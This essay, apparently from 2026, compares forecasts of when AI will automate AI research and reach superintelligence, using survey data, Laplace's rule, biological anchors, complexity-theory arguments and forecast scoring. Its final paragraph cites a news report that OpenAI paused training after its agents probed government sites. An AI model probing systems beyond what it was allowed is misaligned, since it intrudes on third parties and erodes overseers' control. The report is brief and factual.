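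Lambert also quotes Richard Ngo, who thinks superintelligence will take more than eight years. Ngo expects the people predicting an intelligence explosion within a few years to be right about the direction but too early, though he thinks progress will be fast enough for them to feel right.

Insiders may have better data, and Lambert accepts that the companies could have made frightening breakthroughs they haven't published. He thinks the number of agents at work explains more of the alarm than secret breakthroughs do, but he is very uncertain. He wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment.

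That assessment supports the reply. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw data that almost nobody outside Anthropic had seen. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times. On this question, the company's earlier statements were closer to METR's eventual estimate than the outsiders' expectations were.

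But data from inside a company don't always support early dates. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI released richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. The two companies may be progressing at different speeds, or the measure may be too noisy to show a difference reliably. Either way, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably draw different conclusions from what they have seen.

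Access to data might therefore explain much of the difference between Clark and Greenblatt, but company culture would produce the same pattern, and the months between their forecasts might too. Access to data explains little or none of the gap of more than 30 percentage points between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because neither works at a leading AI company.

Another disagreement between an insider and an outsider will soon be settled. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls unlikely. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that would be evidence that Anthropic was overconfident despite its access to internal data.

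The difference in access between AI companies and outsiders may grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models most useful for AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons given for keeping them private were that a release would help competitors and that the company would need its limited computing power for its own research. If that happens, outsiders would have to forecast from models further and further behind the best.

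### How much do benchmarks and slowdowns explain?

Forecasters also differ in how far they trust benchmarks. Alexander reads METR's time horizons and similar measures as suggesting that AI will reach human level near the early end of his range, which begins at 2027. His median is 2034 because he also allows that progress might stall, that AI might be unable to keep learning on the job, or that it might improve more slowly once there are fewer human examples to learn from. His median would be much closer to Kokotajlo's if he trusted the benchmarks completely, and presumably later than 2034 if he were persuaded by Naam, who argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

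Greenblatt's forecasts are a cleaner test because he made two for the same event. In early 2026 he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. New models had exceeded his expectations on benchmarks and elsewhere, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. He didn't go higher partly because AI's judgement was still poor and was improving much more slowly than its ability to work independently. A few months of surprisingly good results therefore raised his probability by less than half the gap that separates it from Clark's.

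Assumptions about deliberate slowdowns matter most for the earliest dates. Christiano's one-in-three estimate and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher both assume that nobody substantially slows development, although Christiano thinks a slowdown will probably be necessary. Greenblatt mostly leaves aggressive policies to slow AI out of his figures, and he says the omission may be a mistake. Metaculus sets no such condition, so a user who expects a long pause should give a later date.

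Suppose there is a 40% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to prevent superintelligence within the year. Christiano's one-in-three estimate would then fall to 20%. If it stayed at 20% every year, the median would be a little over three years away, around the end of 2029. That is still almost three years before Metaculus' date for general AI, even though superintelligence is a more demanding intellectual standard. A slowdown could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it unless it lasted for years. The Metaculus date also comes from July, before the evidence that changed Christiano's mind.

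### How much of the spread remains?

The medians in the table span almost 90 years, but most of that span comes from comparing answers to different questions. In the AI Impacts survey alone, the medians for two nearly equivalent events are 69 years apart. For roughly comparable events before 2029, the probabilities range from Erdil's 20% and Greenblatt's 26% to Kokotajlo's "over 50%" and Clark's 60%. That threefold difference would still matter a great deal to a government deciding what to prepare for.

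The disagreement is smaller than the medians suggest, though. Erdil gives a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that AI surpasses every expert before 2029. Evidence four times as likely in a world where this happens as in one where it doesn't should raise his probability to 50%, which would move his median for the event to around the end of 2028. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge.

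The remaining disagreement is largely about whether rapid progress on well-defined problems will give AI the judgement to direct its own research. Patel thinks it will, by analogy with mathematics. O'Neill and Lambert expect the need for judgement to hold research back for longer. Lambert accepts that AI could soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people will still have to understand the results.

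Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that will help distinguish their views. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the video game store, and control robots well enough to do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed.

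## Could it take centuries or millennia?

The latest median in the surveys is 2116, but several arguments point to waits of centuries or millennia. Most of them were made before 2025, while AI still did very little research. They also concern different events, so an argument that no longer works against automated research may still be a strong reason to doubt that machines will soon run their own chip factories.

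### What would someone who knew nothing expect?

Suppose someone knows only that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and that they hadn't succeeded by 2026. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of ignorance and applied it to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He imagined a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, and treated every possible value of that chance as equally likely beforehand. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

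1 / (n + 2)

If each year counts as one trial, researchers have failed 70 times, so their chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. Multiplying the chances of failure year after year gives

chance of waiting more than k years = 71 / (71 + k)

The median wait is therefore another 71 years, until 2097. There is a 6.6% chance of waiting more than 1,000 years and a 0.7% chance of waiting more than 10,000. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

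*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) identifies two serious faults in this calculation. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, absurdly high odds for such an ambitious project. It also depends on an arbitrary unit of time, since counting each month rather than each year as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

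Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but chose the first year's chance by looking at comparable projects. If that chance is 1 in N, the chance of success after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v controls how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. A higher v means that failures matter less, and Davidson usually set it to 1. One of his comparisons was with 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He considered all his comparisons weak, but on balance he favoured values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. Extending his formula to 2026 gives these waits:

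| Chance of success in the first year | Median wait from 2026 | Chance of waiting more than 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 71 years | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 years | 52% |

Correcting Laplace's excessive optimism therefore makes very late dates much more likely. Besides counting calendar years, Davidson tried counting researchers' work and the computing power they use. Both were growing fast, so each calendar year contained many more trials. His middle estimate of the chance of success by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. Combining all three, and allowing for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which left an 80% chance that it would come after 2100 or never.

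The weakness of all these calculations is that they count every year before success as a complete failure. The year 1966, when programs could barely hold a conversation, lowers the estimate by the same rule as 2026, when agents write most of the code at a leading AI company. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close the field was to success because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best AI systems were nowhere near human level, but it now makes them too low.

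He also tested versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these versions were within a factor of two of those in the simple version, because they included no information about how many steps remained. Evidence of partial success provides some of that information.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much such evidence could matter. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success within 20 years of 2026 is about 5%. If AI as capable as today's is 20 times as likely to exist in a world where success comes within 20 years as in one where it takes longer, that chance rises to 52%. If it is only five times as likely, the chance rises to 21%.

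Even the stronger evidence would only cut the chance of waiting more than 1,000 years from 27% to 14% if that evidence were equally likely for every wait longer than 20 years. To rule out a very long wait, a forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes a wait of 50 years from one of 5,000, such as an estimate of how hard the remaining work could be.

### Evolution as a yardstick

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" offered estimates of this kind. She compared the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system with the amounts that various natural processes had used. Evolution had used the most. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, the evolution anchor covers all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

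According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Cotra assumes that an average of about 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time. Each had the computing power of a nematode (a tiny worm), about 10,000 operations a second, so together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

A large training run in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the anchor is 200 trillion times higher. The table shows how many years it would take to close that gap, and the gaps to two higher estimates that critics have proposed, at three rates of growth.

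| Operations needed | Fivefold growth a year | 30% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra's anchor) | 20 | 125 | 1,100 |
| 10⁴⁷ (evolution on Earth was lucky) | 29 | 180 | 1,600 |
| 10⁶⁰ (simulating the Earth's molecules) | 48 | 290 | 2,600 |

Computing power could not keep growing fivefold a year for 20 years. If a training run costs $500 million today and spending keeps growing 2.5 times a year, within 14 years a single run will cost more than the world's yearly output. If computing power grew fivefold a year for ten years and 30% a year after that, reaching Cotra's anchor would take about 74 years. The millennium-long waits come from growth of 3% a year, which would require chips and spending to stagnate almost permanently.

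The higher rows come from objections that the anchor is too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that Cotra counted only the animals' neurons, although anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in. He thought the error might be many orders of magnitude. The researcher Ege Erdil argued that Earth may have been unusually lucky, since nobody exists to do this calculation on planets where evolution never produced intelligence. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, correcting for this could raise the anchor by a factor of up to a million.

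As a separate check, Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated how much energy the Earth had received from the Sun and how much computation that energy could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations respectively, slightly below Cotra's figure. This supports her estimate a little, though they published the check only as a draft.

But engineers don't have to repeat evolution, which had no goal and mostly shaped bodies, disease resistance and reproduction. They can aim directly at intelligence, start from a vast record of human thought, and change designs deliberately instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Cotra therefore used the anchor as an upper bound.

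Today's AI gives a more direct reason to think the true requirement is far lower. Models trained with roughly 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations already do much of the daily work of AI research. If the evolution anchor were the true requirement, learning to do the rest of that work would take about a hundred trillion times as much computation as training those models did.

Cotra's combined forecast put AGI around the 2050s, which now looks late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to her assumption that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. The choice of anchor mattered much less, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. When John Crox put newer data into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

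### Counting how far the field has come

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, avoided biology altogether. In 2012 he began asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. If the share is f and the pace stays the same, the remaining wait is

20 × (1 − f) / f

A typical answer of 5% gives another 380 years, and 10% gives 180. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that researchers generally gave answers below 10%, and that only one had seen progress accelerate. This method has an advantage over asking for dates, because researchers know more about their field's past than about its future.

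Hanson gave another reason to expect a long wait in an answer that TheBlaze published. He pointed out that the world spends far more on human work than on machines, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. His median for human-level AI was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" that it would not arrive within 30 years.

The same method soon gave much earlier dates when applied to a larger survey. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a wait of 36 years for human-level AI from the answers to a 2016 survey. Answers from respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield imply 142 years, while answers from those who assessed machine learning as a whole imply 32. Two-thirds of respondents said that progress was accelerating, which undermines the method's assumption of a steady pace.

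That assumption greatly affects the estimate. If a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the 20 years from 1992 to 2012, it would need another 380 years at a steady pace. It would need 68 years if its pace doubled every 20 years, and only 21, until 2033, if its pace doubled every five. AI's recent progress in mathematics looks much more like the accelerating cases.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* partly defends Hanson's pessimism. People may discover how much work human-level AI requires only as they solve parts of the problem. If so, researchers in 2012 may have overestimated how far they had come, and researchers today may be making the same mistake. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is 80% of the way there, but it also makes the 5% answers unreliable, and they are the only basis for the 380-year figure.

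Hanson's economic measure lags for different reasons. A share of pay that doubles every year can go from 0.1% to 50% in nine years, and it looks small for most of that time. Companies also take time to adopt a technology after it works. A low share is therefore decent evidence that AI has not yet replaced most workers, but weak evidence that it won't soon be able to do AI research.

### A proof that learning can't get there?

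A proof that the task is infeasible would matter more than any extrapolation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if the work it requires grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer can solve large cases. For example, if the number of steps doubles with each added element, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 elements and 42 billion years for 120.

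In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim and wrote that the Sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a reasonably short program that behaves like a person in new situations at least slightly more often than guessing would. The proof links her task to a problem known to be intractable, which is to decide whether a short program can predict a given set of data perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, she could run it on this data and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

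*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) accepts that no fast method can work on every kind of data, but argues that Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they react to look like natural scenes rather than random dots. The proof covers data from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including codes designed to look random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as those codes.

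Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, but the conclusion becomes that computers can't learn to classify the photographs, which they have been doing since 2012. The same steps would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij's own description of the result seems to allow for this objection. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, she said the theorem holds without additional assumptions about the class of models. Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network design that suits a certain kind of data.

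A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, and that nobody can learn to predict a secret code from its output alone. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such procedures, and that prediction may become easy once the data include the written steps. If the steps or the key stay secret, prediction fails, but only because someone has chosen to hide what the learner needs. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

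Even a correct proof about human-like behaviour would not settle whether AI can automate AI research. AlphaZero surpassed people at Go without learning to play as they do, and a system could design better neural networks without thinking like an engineer. So the theorem is no reason to expect automated research to take millennia, though van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that today's systems are poor models of the human mind.

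### A missing idea

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum calls a human child the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence from less. He thinks understanding how children do this would give AI researchers a roadmap, which implies that they don't yet have one.

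The computer scientist Christopher Kanan told the University of Rochester that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text used to train a large language model. His lab studies how AI could keep learning and adapting, as children do, instead of learning almost everything in advance. If AI research requires people to learn quickly from a few expensive experiments, a system that can't do this might automate all the routine work and then stop improving.

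This is probably the best remaining argument for a long delay in full automation, because it is compatible with everything AI achieved in 2026. A system could write all of a company's code and still be unable to recognise a new idea that is worth years of work. But the argument doesn't help predict how long the delay will be, since someone might publish the missing idea next month or nobody might find it for two centuries. Ahuja and Schmidt include the need for a new paradigm in their list of criticisms, and say only that it might add much more than 30 years. A forecaster who knows nothing else about when the idea will come has to fall back on something like Laplace's rule, with all its problems.

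The need for new ideas can also make forecasts earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, criticised Cotra's 2020 forecast, arguing that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such shift has happened. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, with one notable change around 2024, when models began to use more computation to think before answering. That record is evidence against the claim that existing methods would stall early, but it can't show that they will be enough to produce AI that improves without human feedback.

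AI systems can also search for the missing idea, and they can test many more variations than people can. This should help if the idea combines known methods. But if finding it requires the kind of judgement AI systems lack, adding more of them might help very little.

### Can one doubling take a million years?

AI could also automate research soon but then improve extremely slowly, if returns to research are weak. An extreme example is a forecast posted to an online forum in early 2026. Its author expects AI to be able to write a machine-learning conference paper independently by 2033, and therefore to start improving itself. But the author calculates that AI's ability would then take about a million years to double, or about a century under a different assumption.

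The calculation starts from the present, when people publish about 20,000 papers a year at the main conferences and AI's ability doubles every six months. The author assumes that the self-improving AI will produce one paper a week, because the experiments for a paper take about that long. People now produce 385 times as many. At 1/385 of the present pace, a doubling would take about 190 years, which the author rounds down to a century.

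The estimate of about three million years assumes that every paper adds the same fixed amount of ability. By 2033 ability would have doubled 14 times, so each paper would add 16,384 times less relative to what AI could already do, and the estimate of 190 years is multiplied by that number. If each paper instead raises ability by the same percentage, this multiplication isn't needed.

Both figures depend on there being only one AI researcher. With 385 systems that each produce a paper a week, the 190 years shrink to six months. Even in the version that gives millions of years, about 6.3 million systems would restore today's pace. The forum calculation doesn't cover the serious question of whether a company could run that many useful experiments.

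### Mines, factories and robots

Independence from human industry is the hardest of the four events, because machines must do everything. Suppose making chips takes 1,000 kinds of material, equipment and repair work, and robots can handle 995 of them. The other five still depend on people, and if those people disappeared, production would stop when the stocks and spare parts ran out. An AI company, by contrast, can automate most of its research and benefit from each part it automates, even if people still do the rest.

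Physical work is also hard to speed up. A program can test new code in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build, and engineers discover many of its problems only by running it. If a robot economy started at a millionth of the size of today's industry, it would reach today's size in 20 years if it doubled every year, or in 200 years if it doubled every ten. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, since no such economy exists.

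People may also never hand over the last jobs to AI systems. As long as human technicians are available and reasonably cheap, a company has little reason to design a supply chain that could run without them.

The main reply is that AI could invent better ways to build things. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If each century of progress took three years, robotics that would take human engineers 300 years would take nine. That assumes building and testing hardware would speed up as much as thinking, which is the point in dispute.

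In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to an AI system that controls laboratories and factories and can produce a century's worth of technology in one year. He gives a 50% chance that this will take ten years or less and a 25% chance that it will take more than 50. His main reason for thinking it could take that long is that inventors normally need many people to use and tinker with one generation of technology before they can design the next.

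Very few people have studied this with actual designs. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to work out what large numbers of capable AI systems could build, and how soon. It reports finding only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could make. The same essay describes how Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used physics and a probe design from the 1980s to argue that humanity could begin colonising the reachable universe within decades. Such studies can show that physics permits fast growth, but they leave out thousands of practical details that a working chip industry depends on.

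### Which events could still be that far away?

None of these arguments bears on training without human judgement, which already happens.

Fully automating AI research could still take centuries, but that is no longer a reasonable central estimate. For it to take that long, people and their AI assistants would have to miss a necessary idea for generations, or growth in computing power and research would have to collapse, perhaps after a war or a lasting ban. Alexander attributes much of the probability he gives to human-level AI arriving after 2045 to "residual uncertainty" that he is fundamentally wrong about everything, and to respect for intelligent people who expect slow progress.

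Eli Lifland's August forecast gives a 10% chance that an automated coder won't arrive before October 2070. If the probability of longer waits falls off as slowly as Laplace's rule implies, the chance of waiting more than 1,000 years is about 1%. The chance would be somewhat higher for full automation, which is harder. Nobody can test these thousand-year estimates, and they depend almost entirely on how the probability is assumed to fall off.

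Self-sustaining improvement could plausibly take centuries or never happen, even if automated research comes soon, because the returns to that research might be too weak on a fixed supply of chips. But new ideas or more hardware could restart progress, so a stall would last that long only if many attempts to end it failed.

Very late dates are most plausible for when AI could do without human industry. The 2026 evidence comes almost entirely from software and mathematics, so we can infer little from it about how soon robots could repair a chip factory without human help.

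## How should a forecast this uncertain be stated, checked and used?

A forecaster who takes both the 2027 dates and the century-long waits seriously can give each model a weight and combine their probabilities, rather than picking one.

### Combining models that disagree

Consider three models of when AI will be able to do all AI research. In the fast model, current trends continue. In the middle one, AI learns to judge research directions much more slowly than it learned to code. In the slow one, progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that within each model the event is equally likely to happen in any year that it hasn't happened already. If the median waits are 2, 10 and 60 years and the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance of waiting more than t years is

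0.5 × 2^(−t/2) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/60)

The table compares this forecast with one that gives the fast model less weight.

| | Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weights of 30%, 40% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 29% | 21% |
| Chance within 5 years | 51% | 38% |
| Chance within 10 years | 66% | 52% |
| Chance of more than 100 years | 6% | 9% |
| Median wait | about 5 years | about 9 years |
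| Mean wait | about 23 years | about 33 years |

The forecaster has to average the probabilities for each date, not the median dates. With the first set of weights, the three medians average 16 years, but the event has a 73% chance of happening before then.

The median and the mean depend on different parts of the forecast. If the slow model's median doubled to 120 years, the combined median would rise by little more than a month. The mean would rise from 23 years to 40, and the chance of waiting more than a century from 6% to 11%. People planning for the next five years therefore need to consider how much weight the slow model deserves, but can ignore most arguments about how slow it is.

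There is no formula for the weights, but a forecaster should at least avoid counting the same evidence several times. For example, several of the methods that gave the AI Futures Project a date in 2027 or 2028 extend recent data from one company, so they should share one weight. The models also have to predict the same event under the same conditions.

### What could more data settle?

Some of the uncertainty is about numbers within a forecasting model, such as how much AI speeds up research today, and better measurements would reduce it. The choice between models is harder to settle because, as Toner and colleagues found, people with opposing views can often explain the same data.

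Data can still change how much weight a forecaster gives each model if the models assigned different probabilities to what happened. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the 1.7 that METR's November figures imply. If a rival model had given 20%, and a forecaster had trusted the two equally, the forecaster should now give the rival at least 83% of the weight, assuming METR's estimate is right. This calculation is possible only if somebody wrote down the rival's probability in advance, and most sceptical arguments don't include one.

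Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend looking for the hidden assumptions behind each prediction. Experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other, but once they find the assumption they disagree about, they may be able to test it. In the debate about self-sustaining improvement, one such assumption is that researchers can learn enough from small experiments when they can't afford large ones.

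Time passing without the event is also evidence. After two such years in the first mixture, the fast model's weight falls from 50% to 35%, and the slow model's rises from 20% to 28%. The median remaining wait is then 7.5 years, up from 5 originally. A forecaster can therefore learn more and become less certain about the date. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, one of its forecasters replied that on average it should, but signs of slower progress could spread the probability over more years.

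### Precise numbers and vague words

A figure such as "51% within five years" can look like a measurement, even though the weights behind it are guesses. A moderate change to those weights reduced the figure to 38%. Readers also tend to remember one date and forget the range. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had been pushed back by about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034, although Daniel Kokotajlo had stressed how uncertain his forecast was.

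Lambert's objection is deeper because, if he is right, there may be no single date to forecast. He expects AI to take over jobs such as "AI researcher" gradually and incompletely, because these jobs developed around people's abilities and AI is much better at some things than others.

The main objection to vague forecasts is that nobody can check them. When Dario Amodei wrote in November that AI may soon be able to build its own successor, he gave no date after which readers could call him wrong. Armstrong and Sotala cite a predicted "Omega point" in 2040, which has a date but leaves readers to work out what would count as one. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, but had to define the term more precisely before anyone could test the prediction.

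Precise predictions also make it easier for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. He later estimated that it was about 20 times longer and, in his essay for Redwood Research, called his earlier figure a clear error. If he had predicted only that the horizon would be longer, he would have been right and might not have noticed how much he had underestimated the difference.

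Making a claim testable can also show how little it rules out. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a proof that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A program could still outperform people in every situation a person will ever encounter, even though the proof seems to rule out general AI.

Forecasters can reduce false precision by rounding their numbers and showing how the result changes under other assumptions. Rounding 51% to 50% loses almost no information, whereas replacing it with "fairly likely" leaves readers to choose their own number. Lambert's objection is a good reason to forecast specific, measurable tasks instead of whole jobs, as he recommends.

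### How well have past forecasts done?

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their deaths. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

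The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions according to who had made them.

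| Who made the prediction | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group knows more, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this as a plausible source of bias, along with a greater tendency to publish optimistic predictions. It concludes that AI predictions are probably less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

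The 15-to-25-year pattern counts against AI forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s, but people often wrongly cite it as proof that all AI forecasts are worthless. The same prediction made in 2012 gives a range of 2027 to 2037, which is close to many current forecasts and could still be right.

Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In a talk on his work with Sotala, Armstrong recalled that participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had expected to get close to general AI in a few months. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limits. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that experts were generally overconfident, models did better than expert judgement, and forecasters should allow for more uncertainty.

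Recent forecasts have also missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it in February, they found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that rate stayed constant, the events it describes for June 2027 would happen around August 2028.

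Scott Alexander had suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so even well-calibrated forecasters should have expected events to move more slowly. The AI Futures Project also thought the grade might be too harsh on one point. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published its trial. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two results measure different things, but together they show that a grade after one year is a poor guide to the next.

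*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from an essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It acknowledges that grading its own predictions involves judgement, and publishes a reason for every verdict.

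A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for predictions made with 48% confidence but terrible for predictions made with 90%, so forecasters need to give probabilities if their accuracy is to be judged. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every expert before 2029. He will score 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% will score 0.25 either way.

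One result would still be weak evidence about who forecasts better. If the event happens, the 50% forecast will have given it only 2.5 times the probability that Erdil's did. Judging people's skill takes many predictions about nearer events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that collected such predictions, partly because so few people say exactly how fast AI has progressed or whether anyone predicted it.

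### What does changing a forecast show?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later. A reader told the project that such a large change had made them trust the team less, and asked for small, testable milestones, each with a named forecaster. Three months later, the team moved its dates earlier again and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

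A good forecaster should expect to revise their estimate in both directions. If they think the next piece of evidence will probably raise it, they must also expect that the evidence could lower it by more. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and the next report will move this to either 60% or 10%. They must think the 60% result has a 40% chance and the 10% result a 60% chance, because the two results average 30% only with those odds. If a forecaster's probability for the same event by the same year keeps moving in the same direction, they may be reacting too slowly.

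A forecaster's median date can keep moving later without any mistake. In the first mixture, the median starts about five years away. If the event hasn't happened after two years, the correctly updated median is 7.5 years away, or 9.5 years from the original starting point, so to an outsider the date seems to recede as time passes.

A forecaster can also change their mind too much. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the squares of all the changes, including the last jump to 0% or 100%, add up on average to p × (1 − p), where p is the first probability. If p is 30%, this is 0.21. If the forecast went from 30% to 60%, then to 20% and 70%, and the event then happened, the squares would add up to 0.59. One such history could be bad luck, but many of them would suggest overreaction. Outsiders can't apply this test to the AI Futures Project's headline medians, because the milestone changed twice.

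Changing a forecast in both directions therefore shows some willingness to respond to evidence, but not accuracy, since someone who picked dates at random would do it too. The reasons for each change are more informative. In 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation before 2028 because he hadn't seen unusually fast progress. He saw a reasonable case that the same evidence made automation by 2033 more likely, since it supported a fairly fast trend, but he thought other considerations outweighed this. A forecaster who published only a median couldn't have shown how the evidence affected each date.

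### What is feasible and what will happen

The leading companies' actions in 2026 are another reason for a forecast to state its conditions clearly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). That month, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the pace of improvement. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

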